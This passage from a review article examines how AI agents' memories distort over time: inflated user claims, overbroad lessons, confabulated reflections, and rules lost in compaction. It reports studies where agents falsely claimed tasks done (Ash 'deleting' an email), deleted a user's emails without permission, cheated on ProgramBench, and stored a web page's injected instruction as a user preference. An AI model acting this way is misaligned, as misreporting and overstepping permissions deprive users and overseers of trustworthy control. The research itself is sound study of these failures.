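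A stored preference had a stronger effect. When Cahyono placed the line "Prefers short, simple answers" in memory, all five models left out critical points more often. Gemini's rate rose from 16% to 64% and Haiku's from 4% to 14%. Models can record such a preference after a single request. When a user asked for a two-line summary of one news article, GLM-5.3 Flash recorded a general preference for brevity in 45% of episodes.

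How the user phrases something also affects whether an agent saves it. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, tested this with doubtful claims, such as the claim that throwing things out is never the right way to deal with a cluttered room. A user made the claim over five turns. A new session, which could see only the agent's notes, then answered three neutral questions. The tests covered sixteen models in two agent frameworks, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw.

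The same claim appeared as a passing opinion, a fact about the situation, a signed note from the user or a procedure for future tasks. Hermes-Agent saved 74% of the signed notes, 57% of the procedures and 23% of the opinions. OpenClaw saved 77% of the procedures and 7% of the opinions. The claims were equally doubtful in every version, but the agents filtered them by how settled they sounded. This filter is reasonable in itself, since a procedure is more likely to be useful later than a passing thought.

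In 38.8% of the runs that Mao and colleagues annotated, the agent gave a user's claim more authority than the user had, recording it as a stable preference, a fact or a reusable procedure. In 25% of runs, the agent's note left out that the claim came from the user. Cahyono found a more extreme case, in which Gemini and DeepSeek summarised a web page containing a line addressed to AI assistants and recorded that line as the user's own preference every time.

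When an agent had saved the claim, its later answers relied on it in 68.1% of runs, compared with 35.6% when it had not. The second figure is high because a model may agree with such a claim without having seen it before. The 32.5-point gap exaggerates the effect of saving, since some claims are more persuasive and some models more compliant. It narrows to 28.4 points among runs of the same task and 25.3 among runs of the same model and framework. Neither comparison seems to hold both the task and the model fixed. The newest models from four of the developers relied on claims less often, but saving still made a large difference, with rates of 40.8% when the claim was saved and 16.8% when it was not.

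Agents also relied on saved claims when the later questions concerned a different domain. They did so in 43.4% of runs on these tasks, compared with 17.8% for unsaved claims.

Telling an agent not to save such claims helped, perhaps not only because it wrote fewer notes. For MiniMax-M3 in Hermes-Agent, a strong instruction cut the share of runs with a saved claim from 22.8% to 14.2%, and the share with later reliance from 35.3% to 29.3%. Later reliance occurred in 30% of runs without a saved claim, which implies about 53% of runs with one. At those rates, the drop in saving alone would have lowered overall reliance only to about 33%. The notes the agent still wrote were also less likely to overstate the claim, which may explain some of the remaining drop.

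### Testing a lesson where it should not apply

A lesson that is too broad will usually pass a test on the episode that produced it. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, therefore tested lessons elsewhere. They had an agent write a free-form lesson u after each episode and added it to memory. For a group of tasks C, the effect of the lesson is the average change in score:

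$\Delta_C(u) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{x \in C} \left[ J(\Theta \oplus u, x) - J(\Theta, x) \right]$

Here J is the score an automatic checker gives on task x, Θ is the agent without the lesson, and Θ ⊕ u is the agent with it. The groups were small variations on the original episode, tasks that need the same approach, tasks that only look similar, and tasks the agent had already solved.

In a study they call exploratory, Tang and colleagues found that many lessons helped on tasks that needed the same approach but did damage on tasks that only looked similar. Broad lessons without clear conditions did substantially more harm than specific ones, both on these similar-looking tasks and on tasks the agent could already do. Keeping only the lessons that improved the original episode did not prevent errors from accumulating. These results don't necessarily conflict with the finding that a note's rated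 scope hardly predicted harm, because the ratings and the later tasks were different. Lessons about how to do a task may also have different effects from notes about what a user allows.

Their remedy treats each lesson as a hypothesis to refute. The agent must state when the lesson applies, what to do differently, what result to expect and how to check it. A lesson about booking flights, for example, might apply only when the user asks for a return trip and gives both dates. The system adds the lesson temporarily and tests the agent on 8 tasks that the lesson should help with, 16 designed to expose overgeneralisation and 16 that the agent already solves. It keeps the lesson if the average gain is at least 3 points, no more than 5% of the overgeneralisation tasks fail, and the average loss on already solved tasks is at most 1 point. If a useful lesson fails only in a recognisable group of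 cases, the system narrows the lesson's condition once and retests it.

With 16 trick tasks, one failure gives a failure rate of 6.25%, so a lesson has to pass all of them to be accepted. A lesson that misfires in 10% of such situations would still be accepted about 19% of the time. Tang and colleagues report an average failure rate of 1.28% among accepted lessons in one run, which does not fit these default settings. They may have used more tasks in that run or counted failures differently.

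In that run, the system accepted 104 of 380 candidate lessons. It rejected another 101 that improved performance on the target tasks enough to qualify but failed on 23% of the trick tasks. Without the trick tasks, the share of accepted lessons that were harmful rose from 3.6% to 10.6%. Part of that rise follows from the test's design, since it selects against this sort of harm. Success on WebArena, a more independent measure, fell from 39.8% to 37.4%. It fell further, to 36.7%, when a language model judged the lessons instead of an automatic checker.

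This approach needs tasks whose results a program can check. It suits a lesson about booking flights better than a note about kindness or permission, where the right answer depends on what the user meant. For stored preferences, Cahyono tried a remedy that applies when the model reads its memory. The model first saw only the question and the remembered facts about the user's situation, such as an attached garage, and listed what the user must know. It then saw the notes about the user's anxiety or taste for short answers, and wrote a simple answer that had to include the listed points. In a test with an anxious user who wanted things kept simple, the share of answers missing a critical point fell from 68% to 44% for Gemini and from 47% to 19% for DeepSeek. No model's rate fell all the way to its level with neutral memory.

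For permissions, Liang and colleagues suggest recording who gave the permission, for which task and on what occasion, and having the agent ask again before doing something irreversible based on a remembered preference. They have not tested either idea. Their results suggest that asking again may help more, since agents often ignored the limits of notes that looked narrow.

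## How do false memories get written, and why do they last?

A false memory, such as the claim that the export tool also failed on a small table, has no basis in the transcript, whereas an overly broad rule at least starts from something that happened. But the false memory reads like a test result, so there is little reason to doubt it in a later session.

In psychology, a person confabulates when they give a coherent but false account of the past without meaning to deceive anyone. They mistake something their own mind produced for something they observed. Here, an agent confabulates when it writes a false account of an episode into its memory, without meaning to deceive, and later sessions reuse that account.

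*Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) distinguishes false memories from ordinary hallucinations, in which a model makes something up in a single answer. An ordinary hallucination can end with the conversation, but a false note returns in every session that loads it, and a correct answer in the next session doesn't remove it. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) instead counts false changes to memory as a kind of hallucination, and the benchmark *HaluMem* (2025) scores them that way.

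### Fourteen reflections about a tomato

Dixit and colleagues looked for confabulation in published logs of Reflexion, a design in which an agent writes a reflection on what went wrong before retrying a task. In the logs, GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, made up to 15 attempts at each of 134 household tasks in ALFWorld. It wrote at least one reflection on 50 of the tasks.

To find memories that had stopped changing, they computed a Reflection Repetition Rate for each task:

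$\mathrm{RRR} = \frac{|\{r_i : i \ge 1,\ \exists\, j < i,\ \mathrm{sim}(r_i, r_j) \ge 0.85\}|}{|M| - 1}$

M is the list of reflections, starting with r<sub>0</sub>, and sim compares the wording of two reflections on a scale from 0 to 1. The rate is the share of reflections after the first that nearly copy an earlier one. If an agent writes four reflections, and the second and fourth nearly copy the first, the rate is two-thirds. Dixit and colleagues call a memory frozen when the rate is at least 0.5. They found frozen memories in 16 of the 50 tasks.

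An agent with the right diagnosis might well repeat it, so the researchers also checked whether each reflection named the task's object. In the 16 frozen tasks, none of the 121 reflections did. In one task, the agent had to put a cooled mug in the coffee machine. All 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, even though it saw the correct task description at the start of every attempt.

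The frozen tasks took 7.6 attempts on average, compared with 1.5 for tasks where the reflections kept changing. Repeating a reflection may have caused the extra failures, but a hard task also gives the agent more chances to repeat one. To separate these explanations, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks and wiped the agent's memory before each attempt. Two tasks that had originally taken seven and eight attempts now took one. The agent did not solve the other 14 within its limit of ten attempts.

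Chance, or some difference between the two runs, must explain at least part of the improvement on those two tasks, because the original agent had no reflections on its first attempt either, and it failed. The improvement is therefore weaker evidence that the reflections did harm than the researchers, who treat it as proof, suggest.

According to the paper, the original agent solved none of the 16 tasks within ten attempts. Yet the paper's column of original results lists solutions after 2 to 14 attempts, including 12 within ten. It is hard to see how an agent could solve so many tasks if all its notes were about the wrong objects. Dixit and colleagues took the correct object from the name of each task's folder. If the folders were matched to the wrong logs, the reflections could have been about the right task, and they report no check that would rule this out. When they reran the same tasks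 with GPT-4o mini, all 142 reflections named the right object. The newer model may confabulate less, but a mismatch in the old logs would produce the same difference.

### Why the repair solved so little

Dixit and colleagues then replaced the agent's self-diagnosis with a small program. It listed actions in each transcript that got the reply "Nothing happens" or that the agent had repeated in a loop. The model received this list with the task description, explained each failure in a sentence, and wrote a new plan.

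The share of reflections that named the right object rose from 0% to 86%, and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. But the agent solved only 3 of the 16 tasks, including the two it also solved with no memory, so only one success depended on the repair. In that task, which involved a mug and a desk lamp, the agent had kept following a search plan that didn't fit the room. Once it saw exactly which action had failed, it looked for another lamp and finished the task.

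The gap between 86% and 3 of 16 shows that a false belief about the task was at most one of the agent's problems. An agent that knows it has to cool a mug must still find the mug, take it to the fridge and type each command in the form the game accepts. GPT-4o mini named the right object every time but solved only two tasks, no more than the older model with an empty memory. In one task, it also made a new kind of mistake, entering the numbered headings of its own plan as game commands for nine attempts in a row.

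The 86% partly reflects the design of the repair. The new prompt repeats the task description and tells the model to name the exact objects, so a model can score well by copying the names from the description. A reflection can name the mug and still be wrong about why the attempt failed.

The researchers blame pass-or-fail feedback, which leaves the model to invent a plausible explanation for its failure. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems in which the agent sees which test failed, 4 of 23 memories were frozen (17%). On the shopping benchmark WebShop, where it learns only the outcome, 55 of 67 were (82%). This fits the AppWorld playbooks, in which models given pass-or-fail feedback invented harmful rules about their grader. The benchmarks differ in many other ways, though, and detailed feedback doesn't guarantee a good diagnosis. In one frozen HumanEval problem, the agent wrote nine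 times that its function failed to update the bounds of a search, and never identified the input that made it fail. When Dixit and colleagues put the failing test into the reflection prompt, the agent solved two of the four frozen problems, the same number as before, because it solved one it had previously failed and failed one it had previously solved.

### Results from a command that never finished

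An agent can also build a false memory out of real observations. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) describes an incident in Claude Code on 11 July 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 ran a script that was meant to send a series of queries to an outside service and then save all the results in one file. The first two queries succeeded and their results appeared on the screen, but a time limit stopped the script before it saved anything.

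When Claude Code compacted the session, its summary listed the two queries as completed, with their results, and omitted that the script had died. A new session with Opus 4.6 accepted the results as established data, as did a separate Claude chat when the researcher mentioned them there. The output file contained no successful queries, only eleven failed ones, presumably from another run.

The paper's subtitle calls these results fabricated, which is a little strong, since the service had returned them. The false part was the implication that the job had finished and the data were safe. That is hard to notice in a summary because "completed" can describe either a result on a screen or a result in a file. The same thing could happen with the customer table if the tool printed "40,000 rows written" just before it timed out.

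One documented case shows that the error can happen, but not how often. The researcher found three more errors within two days and calls them structurally identical, but they resemble the first only loosely. In one, Claude reported that a database process was working when it had been failing silently for twenty days, which involved no killed command or invented result. All four incidents came from one person's long sessions with one product, and Anthropic has not published enough about its compaction for outsiders to identify the cause.

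Broader studies make the incident less surprising. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), researchers deliberately broke the tools agents were using. In 6 to 26% of the runs with a fault, agents confidently asserted a result they had never obtained, and the rate was up to 38% when the tool returned partial data. Agents admitted failure more often when the tool refused outright. A command killed after printing some output resembles the partial-data case. However, these figures are for the agents' answers, and it is an inference that agents would also record false results in their notes.

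*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused each failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out a specific entry in its summary. No tool output supported 22 of those entries, and tool output contradicted another 3, so unfounded entries are not limited to one user's setup. But the failures came from only ten scenarios, and a study of failed runs can't show how many unfounded entries did no harm. The only evidence of the specific error with killed commands is still the one case.

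Sometimes an agent's account is false before it is ever summarised. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave agents email accounts and lasting memory, and invited twenty researchers to try to break them over two weeks. One researcher told an agent called Ash a secret and then asked it to delete the email about it. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it wiped its own email setup, which also cut off its access to the mailbox where it could have checked the result. It reported the secret deleted, but its owner could still see the message on the provider's website. The next day, the owner asked Ash to summarise the previous day in a public post, and Ash wrote that "Nuclear options work". Ash had reported a deletion that never happened, which is a different error from overrating an answer it really gave. Shapira and colleagues describe several false reports of completed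 tasks, but they were looking for weaknesses and did not estimate how often such reports occur.

### Why new evidence fails to remove a false note

A false note does more harm if it survives the next contrary observation. It may survive partly because the agent reads it as evidence, and the note no longer shows how weak its basis was.

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested this with an agent that decides on requests for access to a system. The requests came from Alice, an employee who had permission only to view. When the agent's memory contained "Alice's clearance is admin", all five models wrongly granted 81% of her requests. When it contained "Alice is probably an admin", the two Claude models granted none, and the other three granted 24 to 40%. Four of the five models responded mainly to how certain the sentence sounded, and adding that the claim came from a user made little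 difference to them.

Memory software often removes uncertainty from the remarks it stores. Kwon tested mem0 and LangMem, two products that turn conversations into stored facts, with a tentative remark about Alice's promotion. Both rewrote it as a flat statement every time, while software that stored the conversation word for word never did.

Another reason is that each new note starts from the old one. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *KEEPER*, study agents that rewrite their memory after every step:

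$p_t = f_\theta(g, p_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$

The new memory p<sub>t</sub> depends on the goal g, the previous memory, the last action a<sub>t−1</sub> and the current observation o<sub>t</sub>. Most of what an agent needs to remember is not in its current observation, so copying claims from the previous memory is usually right. For example, an agent that has cooled a mug needs to remember that after leaving the fridge. But copying also preserves errors. Choi and colleagues use the term self-consistency bias for the persistence of a claim that was already wrong.

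They followed two such claims through one episode. The agent's memory placed it in the bathroom and described a metal pot as containing an unknown substance. The next observation showed that the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. The agent corrected the room in its new memory but kept the substance, and it went on recording the substance through several more updates while repeatedly observing an empty pot. The claim then became vague and finally disappeared, without the agent ever recording that the pot was empty. Meanwhile, the agent got the room wrong again after correcting it.

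Choi and colleagues chose this episode because it showed the problem, so it illustrates the mechanism but is not evidence of how common it is. The agents in their study used small models of two to three billion parameters. The researchers also trained agents to be less sensitive to changes in the incoming memory, which raised scores on new ALFWorld tasks from 92.5% to 94.8%. But they did not measure whether false claims disappeared sooner, and an agent that forgot more would also lose true ones.

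Copies can mislead an agent further if it counts them as separate evidence. Suppose an agent treats a note as right 80% of the time and its own observations as right 95% of the time. It starts undecided about whether a pot contains a substance, reads one note saying it does, and then sees an empty pot. The note favours the substance by 4 to 1 and the observation favours an empty pot by 19 to 1, so the agent should put the chance of a substance at 17%. If it takes three copies of the note for independent reports, they favour the substance by 64 to 1, and the chance comes out at 77% after the same observation. Reflexion keeps up to three reflections in view, so the same situation arises when each nearly copies the last. It is a guess that models weigh notes this way, and neither study tests it.

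An agent may also act on a false memory even when it knows the right answer. In a case from *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), an agent's memory had linked the word "Tuesday" to doubling a total. When a new question mentioned Tuesday but explicitly ruled out doubling, the agent recognised that the answer was 61, yet still answered 122.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), a Google technical report, describes how such an error can spread through a whole memory. While playing Pokémon Blue, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a list of goals and a summary that it renewed every 100 turns. Every 1,000 turns, the system compressed the summaries again. A thirsty guard in the game blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes he wants tea, which doesn't exist in the original. Gemini became convinced that it needed the tea and spent many hours looking for it.

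Google calls the worst cases "context poisoning", in which false information about the game gets into many parts of the goals and summary and can take a very long time to undo. A second copy of Gemini reviewed the play every 25 turns, partly to catch hallucinations, but Google identifies this reviewer as one source of the fixations. In another run, the developer told the model to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game, and it avoided several of these errors. This suggests that the false beliefs came largely from training and that the notes then preserved them. Google gives no count of such episodes.

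### Worse than an empty memory

A note is hard to correct once the agent has lost the evidence behind it. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) tested this with shopping sums. In one, a customer buys 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2, which comes to $46. Kwon misled the model into using a $27 subtotal for the pens, which gave a total of $55. A new session then received one short memory and a correction, such as "the pens subtotal is wrong, recheck that".

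If the memory kept the prices and quantities but dropped the total, the models recovered the right answer in at least 99% of cases. If it kept only the wrong total, they never did, because nobody can recompute a bill from its total. With an empty memory, the models declined to answer, but with the wrong total in memory, some of them gave a wrong answer, usually that total.

The second column below shows how often models gave any wrong answer when they could decline to answer. The third shows how often they repeated the inherited total when they had to enter a number, as many software tools require.

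| Model | Free to decline | Had to enter a number |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 49% |
| Grok 4.3 | 57% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 85% |

With an empty memory, every figure in the table would be zero. A model that has to enter a number with no information also gets it wrong, but its guesses are scattered and don't match the planted total. The wrong memory leads the model to make the same error each time, which makes the push directional.

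A wrong memory is not always worse than none. When models could decline, it was worse for four of the eight that Kwon tested, but not for the OpenAI and Anthropic models. The comparison is also only between an empty memory and one already known to be wrong. Whether an agent benefits from keeping notes depends on how many of them are right, and the database agent described earlier did slightly better with its flawed memory than without one.

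The errors also spread when each session receives only the previous session's memory. Kwon had models keep a running total over eight purchases and planted one wrong figure at the start. On average, Llama got 7.3 of the 8 totals wrong and Sonnet 4.6 got 7.0 wrong, and a correction at the end fixed none of the final totals. Without the planted figure, the models made no errors. Keeping the prices instead of the total worked for short chains, but by the eighth purchase the list no longer fit within the memory's 200-character limit, and keeping prices was no better than keeping the total.

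For the failed export, the equivalent would be to store the error message and the maintenance notice, but not the conclusion that the tool is unreliable. This is hard because the agent has to know which details will matter. When Kwon had a cheap model summarise sessions of about 25 turns on its own, the model tended to keep names and small talk and drop the dull rule that determined the answer. A stronger model then repeated the wrong figure in up to 39% of trials.

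### False facts and false roles

A false note about a tool or a pot misleads an agent about the world, but one about its own role, permissions or treatment might have a wider effect, because these bear on whose wishes it should follow and what it may do without asking. The idea that such a note could change the agent's values is an inference, since none of the experiments above gave an agent a false history of its own role or treatment and then tested what it favoured in unrelated tasks.

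The closest experiment concerns another person's role rather than the agent's own. Kwon's *Manufactured Confidence* also tests a case in which Alice is an admin at first but loses that status in a session the agent never sees. With the outdated record in memory, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly granted 69% or 75% of her requests, depending on the memory product. In a related test with a false record, three models could also consult an authoritative staff directory, and they granted no improper requests. This suggests that the improper grants came from a false belief rather than a change of values. Simply telling the models to distrust their memory stopped the wrong grants, but they then also refused to decide when the memory was correct.

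An agent can be wrong about itself in the same way. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent called Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code publicly to compare it with the supposed copy's. After about six minutes, Flux worked out what had happened and stopped. The mistake affected its behavior during that time, and there is no sign that it had any other effect.

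Ash failed to delete a message and broke its owner's email. In its post about the episode, it presented this as confirmation that "I can and will refuse harmful requests even from authority figures". If Ash took that claim as fact in later sessions, it might give its owner's instructions less weight, but Shapira and colleagues did not test this.

Invented grievances could work similarly. In the experiment by Hall and colleagues, notes from hard sessions shifted the survey answers of agents in later sessions, who could not tell whether the conditions in the notes had been real. The conditions were real, but a false account might have had the same effect. It might also last longer than a false claim about a pot. An agent can look into a pot again, but no single observation could clearly refute a note saying that a user resented the agent's questions, or that the agent's real job is to protect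 the company from its own staff.

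## What is lost when an agent keeps rewriting its own summaries?

A note can also start out accurate and get worse as the agent revises it. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of repeated revision on notes from agents that mostly learned from tasks they had already solved or from correct solutions the researchers supplied, so bad experiences could not explain errors in their notes.

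### The same puzzles, all at once or one at a time

The clearest test used ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, finds the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The researchers took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory and gave the model the correct solutions while it wrote its notes. When it wrote notes from all 19 puzzles in one pass, it still solved them all after 50 rounds of refreshing the notes. Its accuracy fell to about 53% by the tenth round when it instead updated its notes after each puzzle.

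The paper's abstract says that GPT-5.4 fails on 54% of these puzzles. But the main text gives its accuracy as 52.6% in one place and 54% in another, with a failure rate of 46%, so the abstract's figure seems to be the success rate.

Some of the fall could be due to chance, since a model may solve a puzzle once and fail it the next time. The researchers therefore ran the whole procedure ten times on a larger set of 33 puzzles.

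| GPT-5.4's memory | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| Notes after one round | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| Notes after ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The standard deviation between runs was about 5 points, so the small drop after one round could be chance, but the 20-point drop after ten rounds could not. The last column probably overstates the early damage because the researchers chose puzzles that the model could solve without memory. That choice meant the first row had to be 33, but a puzzle that the model solves one time in ten has about a 35% chance of going unsolved in another ten runs, whatever the model's notes contain.

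The pattern also appeared in ALFWorld, the household game, where notes that the model built up in batches scored 17 to 38 points lower than notes it wrote from all the transcripts at once. The notes deteriorated faster when batches mixed different kinds of tasks.

### Better, then worse

Repeated updates can improve an agent's performance at first and then reduce it, so an early test can miss the decline. In ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments, the agent's score rose for about 20 updates and then declined until the test ended at 100, sometimes to below its score without memory. On the shopping benchmark WebShop, an agent used Agent Workflow Memory, a system that extracts reusable routines from transcripts. It succeeded 64% of the time with routines from 8 episodes but 20% with routines from 128, which was no better than having no memory. In one set of WebShop notes, a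 single routine led the agent to keep clicking through pages of results when it should have bought something, and deleting that routine raised the success rate.

Agents that managed their own memory showed a similar pattern. Zhang, Lin and colleagues ran four strong models in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and let them inspect, revise and delete notes freely.

| Model | No memory | Best score with memory | After 400 steps |
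|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Zhang, Lin and colleagues write that every model fell to or below its score without memory, but Sonnet 5 finished 8 points above it. The falls from the best score also look larger than they are, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. If the test used the study's usual 50 held-out puzzles, each score has a standard error of 6 or 7 points. Comparing the last column with the first avoids singling out a lucky score. On average, the four models scored 3 points lower after 400 steps of note-taking than with no notes.

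Prompt length doesn't explain the decline, since padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than 4 points. An automatic search for better instructions recovered part of the loss, but the instructions it found told the model to distrust its memory.

### Wrong groups, missing conditions and narrow examples

To find out what went wrong in the notes, the researchers built a stream of ARC-AGI puzzles of six known types. One error was merging several types into one lesson. A model that could choose what to keep took 71 steps, or 568 examples, to store raw examples of all six types. A model that had to write lessons after every eight examples couldn't wait that long, and it often made this error.

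Another error was dropping the condition under which a lesson applies. In ALFWorld, lessons about putting an object somewhere misled the agent on tasks where it first had to clean the object. A first note can also omit such a condition, but each rewrite adds another chance to lose it. In ScienceWorld, the researchers compared an agent that wrote new notes for each of 15 tasks with one that kept revising a single set of notes to cover them all. According to a model acting as judge, the shared notes accumulated overgeneralised entries about five times as fast, and useless ones about twenty times as fast.

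Notes can also become too specific. When the puzzles all came from one family, the agent's notes fitted the examples it had seen. It still solved exact repeats, but its performance collapsed on simple variations.

These errors could arise when the model first summarises a transcript or when it later revises the summary. To separate the two, Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order and limited how it could change its notes.

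| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrite old notes | 43.2% |
| Add notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Add notes without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the transcripts and write no notes | 76.6% |

They conclude that rewriting old notes is the most damaging single step, but their numbers don't clearly support this. Forbidding edits recovered about 7 of the 33 points between the top and bottom rows, and also hiding the old notes recovered another 20. The model lost the remaining 7 or so by summarising at all. So the largest loss came when the model wrote new notes while it could see its old ones. The theory of iterated learning would predict this, since each learner in it works from its predecessor's conclusions. Deleting notes helped, perhaps because it removed some of their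 influence. But all these figures come from one model on one benchmark.

### Eighteen thousand tokens to a hundred and twenty-two

An agent can also lose most of its memory in a single rewrite. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run of Dynamic Cheatsheet, a system that rewrites its whole memory at each update. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps, the memory had grown to 18,282 tokens by step 60, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the memory in 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no memory. The researchers call this context collapse.

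They distinguish it from brevity bias, the tendency of repeated optimisation to settle on short, generic instructions. They cite an earlier study of prompts for writing software tests, in which the optimiser kept producing nearly the same instruction, to create tests that ensure methods behave as expected. That instruction applies to all software, so it doesn't help the model test any particular program.

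The collapse is a single case, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues do not report how often such collapses happen. ACE avoids them by storing separate entries and merging new ones with ordinary code, so no model rewrites the whole playbook. Gradual loss is still possible. ACE was among the seven memory systems in *Useful Memories Become Faulty*, and every one of them fell from its best score in at least one setting. Full rewriting also does not always give poor results. In the experiments by Pham and colleagues described earlier, Dynamic Cheatsheet's playbooks did far better on AppWorld than ACE's did with pass-or-fail feedback.

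### Rules disappear before goals

If an agent's playbook loses a useful tip, a benchmark will show a drop in success, but losing a rule from a summary may not reduce success at all. In February 2026, a user publicly described telling her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, and then watching it rapidly delete her inbox. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, based an experiment on that incident. They had an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, review an inbox and suggest emails to delete. The user told it "don't act until I tell you to." After 100,000 tokens, the system compacted the session, and the user sent a message such as "continue".

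The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30. The summary kept the user's condition in only 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8%), compared with 28 of the other 75 (37%). In one session, the summary also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user repeated the condition in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Omitting the condition therefore caused much of the harm, but restoring it did not undo everything the summary had changed.

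Wang, Zhang and colleagues then inserted 15 such conditions into long conversations, tool-using sessions and research sessions. On average, the summaries kept 17% of them. They most often dropped conditions on how the agent should work, such as a step it must take before answering. They were more likely to keep a condition if the user stated it late in the session, repeated it or called it important. On one set of sessions, the better systems kept about 90% of conditions when they compacted 10,000 tokens, but far fewer when they compacted 100,000.

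The figure of 17% is probably too pessimistic for the agents most people use. It comes mainly from small open-weight models, and the researchers had built many of the sessions by joining separate conversations on similar topics. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real sessions between programmers and Claude Code. One model extracted 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction, and another checked whether the next summary contained them. It found 81% of the instructions in the summaries, while a judge model from a different developer found about 75%.

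In those sessions, summaries lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what not to do or touch. For example, a summary would nearly always keep the user's request for a login page, but about one time in three it would omit an instruction to leave the payment code alone.

Salle and colleagues also tracked how many rules remained after repeated compactions on ProgramBench, where an agent has to recreate a program without its source code. Three rules against cheating forbid the agent to copy the original program, go online, or submit a wrapper around the original. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth, and 2.65 from the thirtieth. The prompt for the summary had included an explicit request for constraints that should persist.

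The loss slows down over time. The first compaction removed 31% of the rules. If each later one had removed the same share of the remaining rules, less than 3% would have been left after ten compactions, but 36% were. A rule that makes it into one summary evidently has a better chance of making it into the next. These averages also combine models that differ widely. Per summary, GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 rules, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. If the models that omit the most rules also compact most often, they make up more of the later summaries, which exaggerates the rise in missing rules.

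On most of the benchmarks, the agents' scores did not reflect these losses. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each did about equally well whether they compacted early or late, because they could reread their own files to see what they had built, though the files don't contain the rules. The agents that cheated on ProgramBench began before their first compaction, so losing the rules did not start the cheating. Salle and colleagues suggest that the cheating may even have caused the loss, because an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to write it down. In the inbox experiment, by contrast, the agent had obeyed the user until the summary replaced the conversation.

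### Plans become facts, and remarks become permissions

A summary can also keep a statement and lose what qualified it. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) gives an example from a public set of long conversations. Sharon Brown hoped to set up a sports academy and, separately, had supportive friends. The memory system recorded that she was actively building the academy with her friends' support, but nobody in the conversation mentions that she had started work on it or that her friends were helping.

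The researchers checked 400 such notes against the earlier conversation. Depending on the data, the conversation did not support 17 to 21% of them, even after a wider search for evidence. The researchers then followed notes through repeated extraction and consolidation, and counted how often a note's record of an event changed, either in when it happened or in whether it was planned, uncertain or done.

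| Model | Timing wrong at first | Timing wrong by round 4 | Certainty wrong at first | Certainty wrong by round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.4% | 69.7% | 15.8% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3 30B | 7.0% | 91.1% | 12.0% | 92.6% |

Liu and Zhao warn against attributing these steep rises over a few rounds to rewriting alone, because the set of notes and the writing settings also changed between rounds. The measure also counts changes in either direction, so it does not establish that notes usually became more certain. A note that turned a finished project into a plan would count just as much as the one about the academy.

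The source of a claim limits how an agent may use it. Suppose a colleague tells the office agent that the finance folder is probably fine for exports. If the agent records this as "Exports may go to the finance folder", it has turned a passing remark into a permission. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) calls this authority collapse and tests for it with pairs of histories. Both histories contain the same claim, but only one authorises the agent to act on it. After consolidation, the researchers sort each unauthorised claim by whether the memory omits it, keeps its limits, or implies that the agent may do more with it than the source allowed. They count omissions separately because a system that forgot everything would never overstate anything.

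*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations of memory system and model. This count shows how widespread the problem is, but not how often it occurs in any one system. The resulting unauthorised actions stopped when the systems stored each memory with a label stating its authority. Such labels have an advantage over careful wording because ordinary code can copy a label unchanged while a model rewrites the sentence next to it.

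### Does rewriting favour short, certain and general statements?

These results suggest that each rewrite tends to make a statement shorter, more certain and more general, so the limits on an aim disappear before the aim itself. In an invented example from Lam and colleagues' paper, a user's liking for mildly spicy food grows into a love of very spicy food. The example fits this pattern but is only an illustration.

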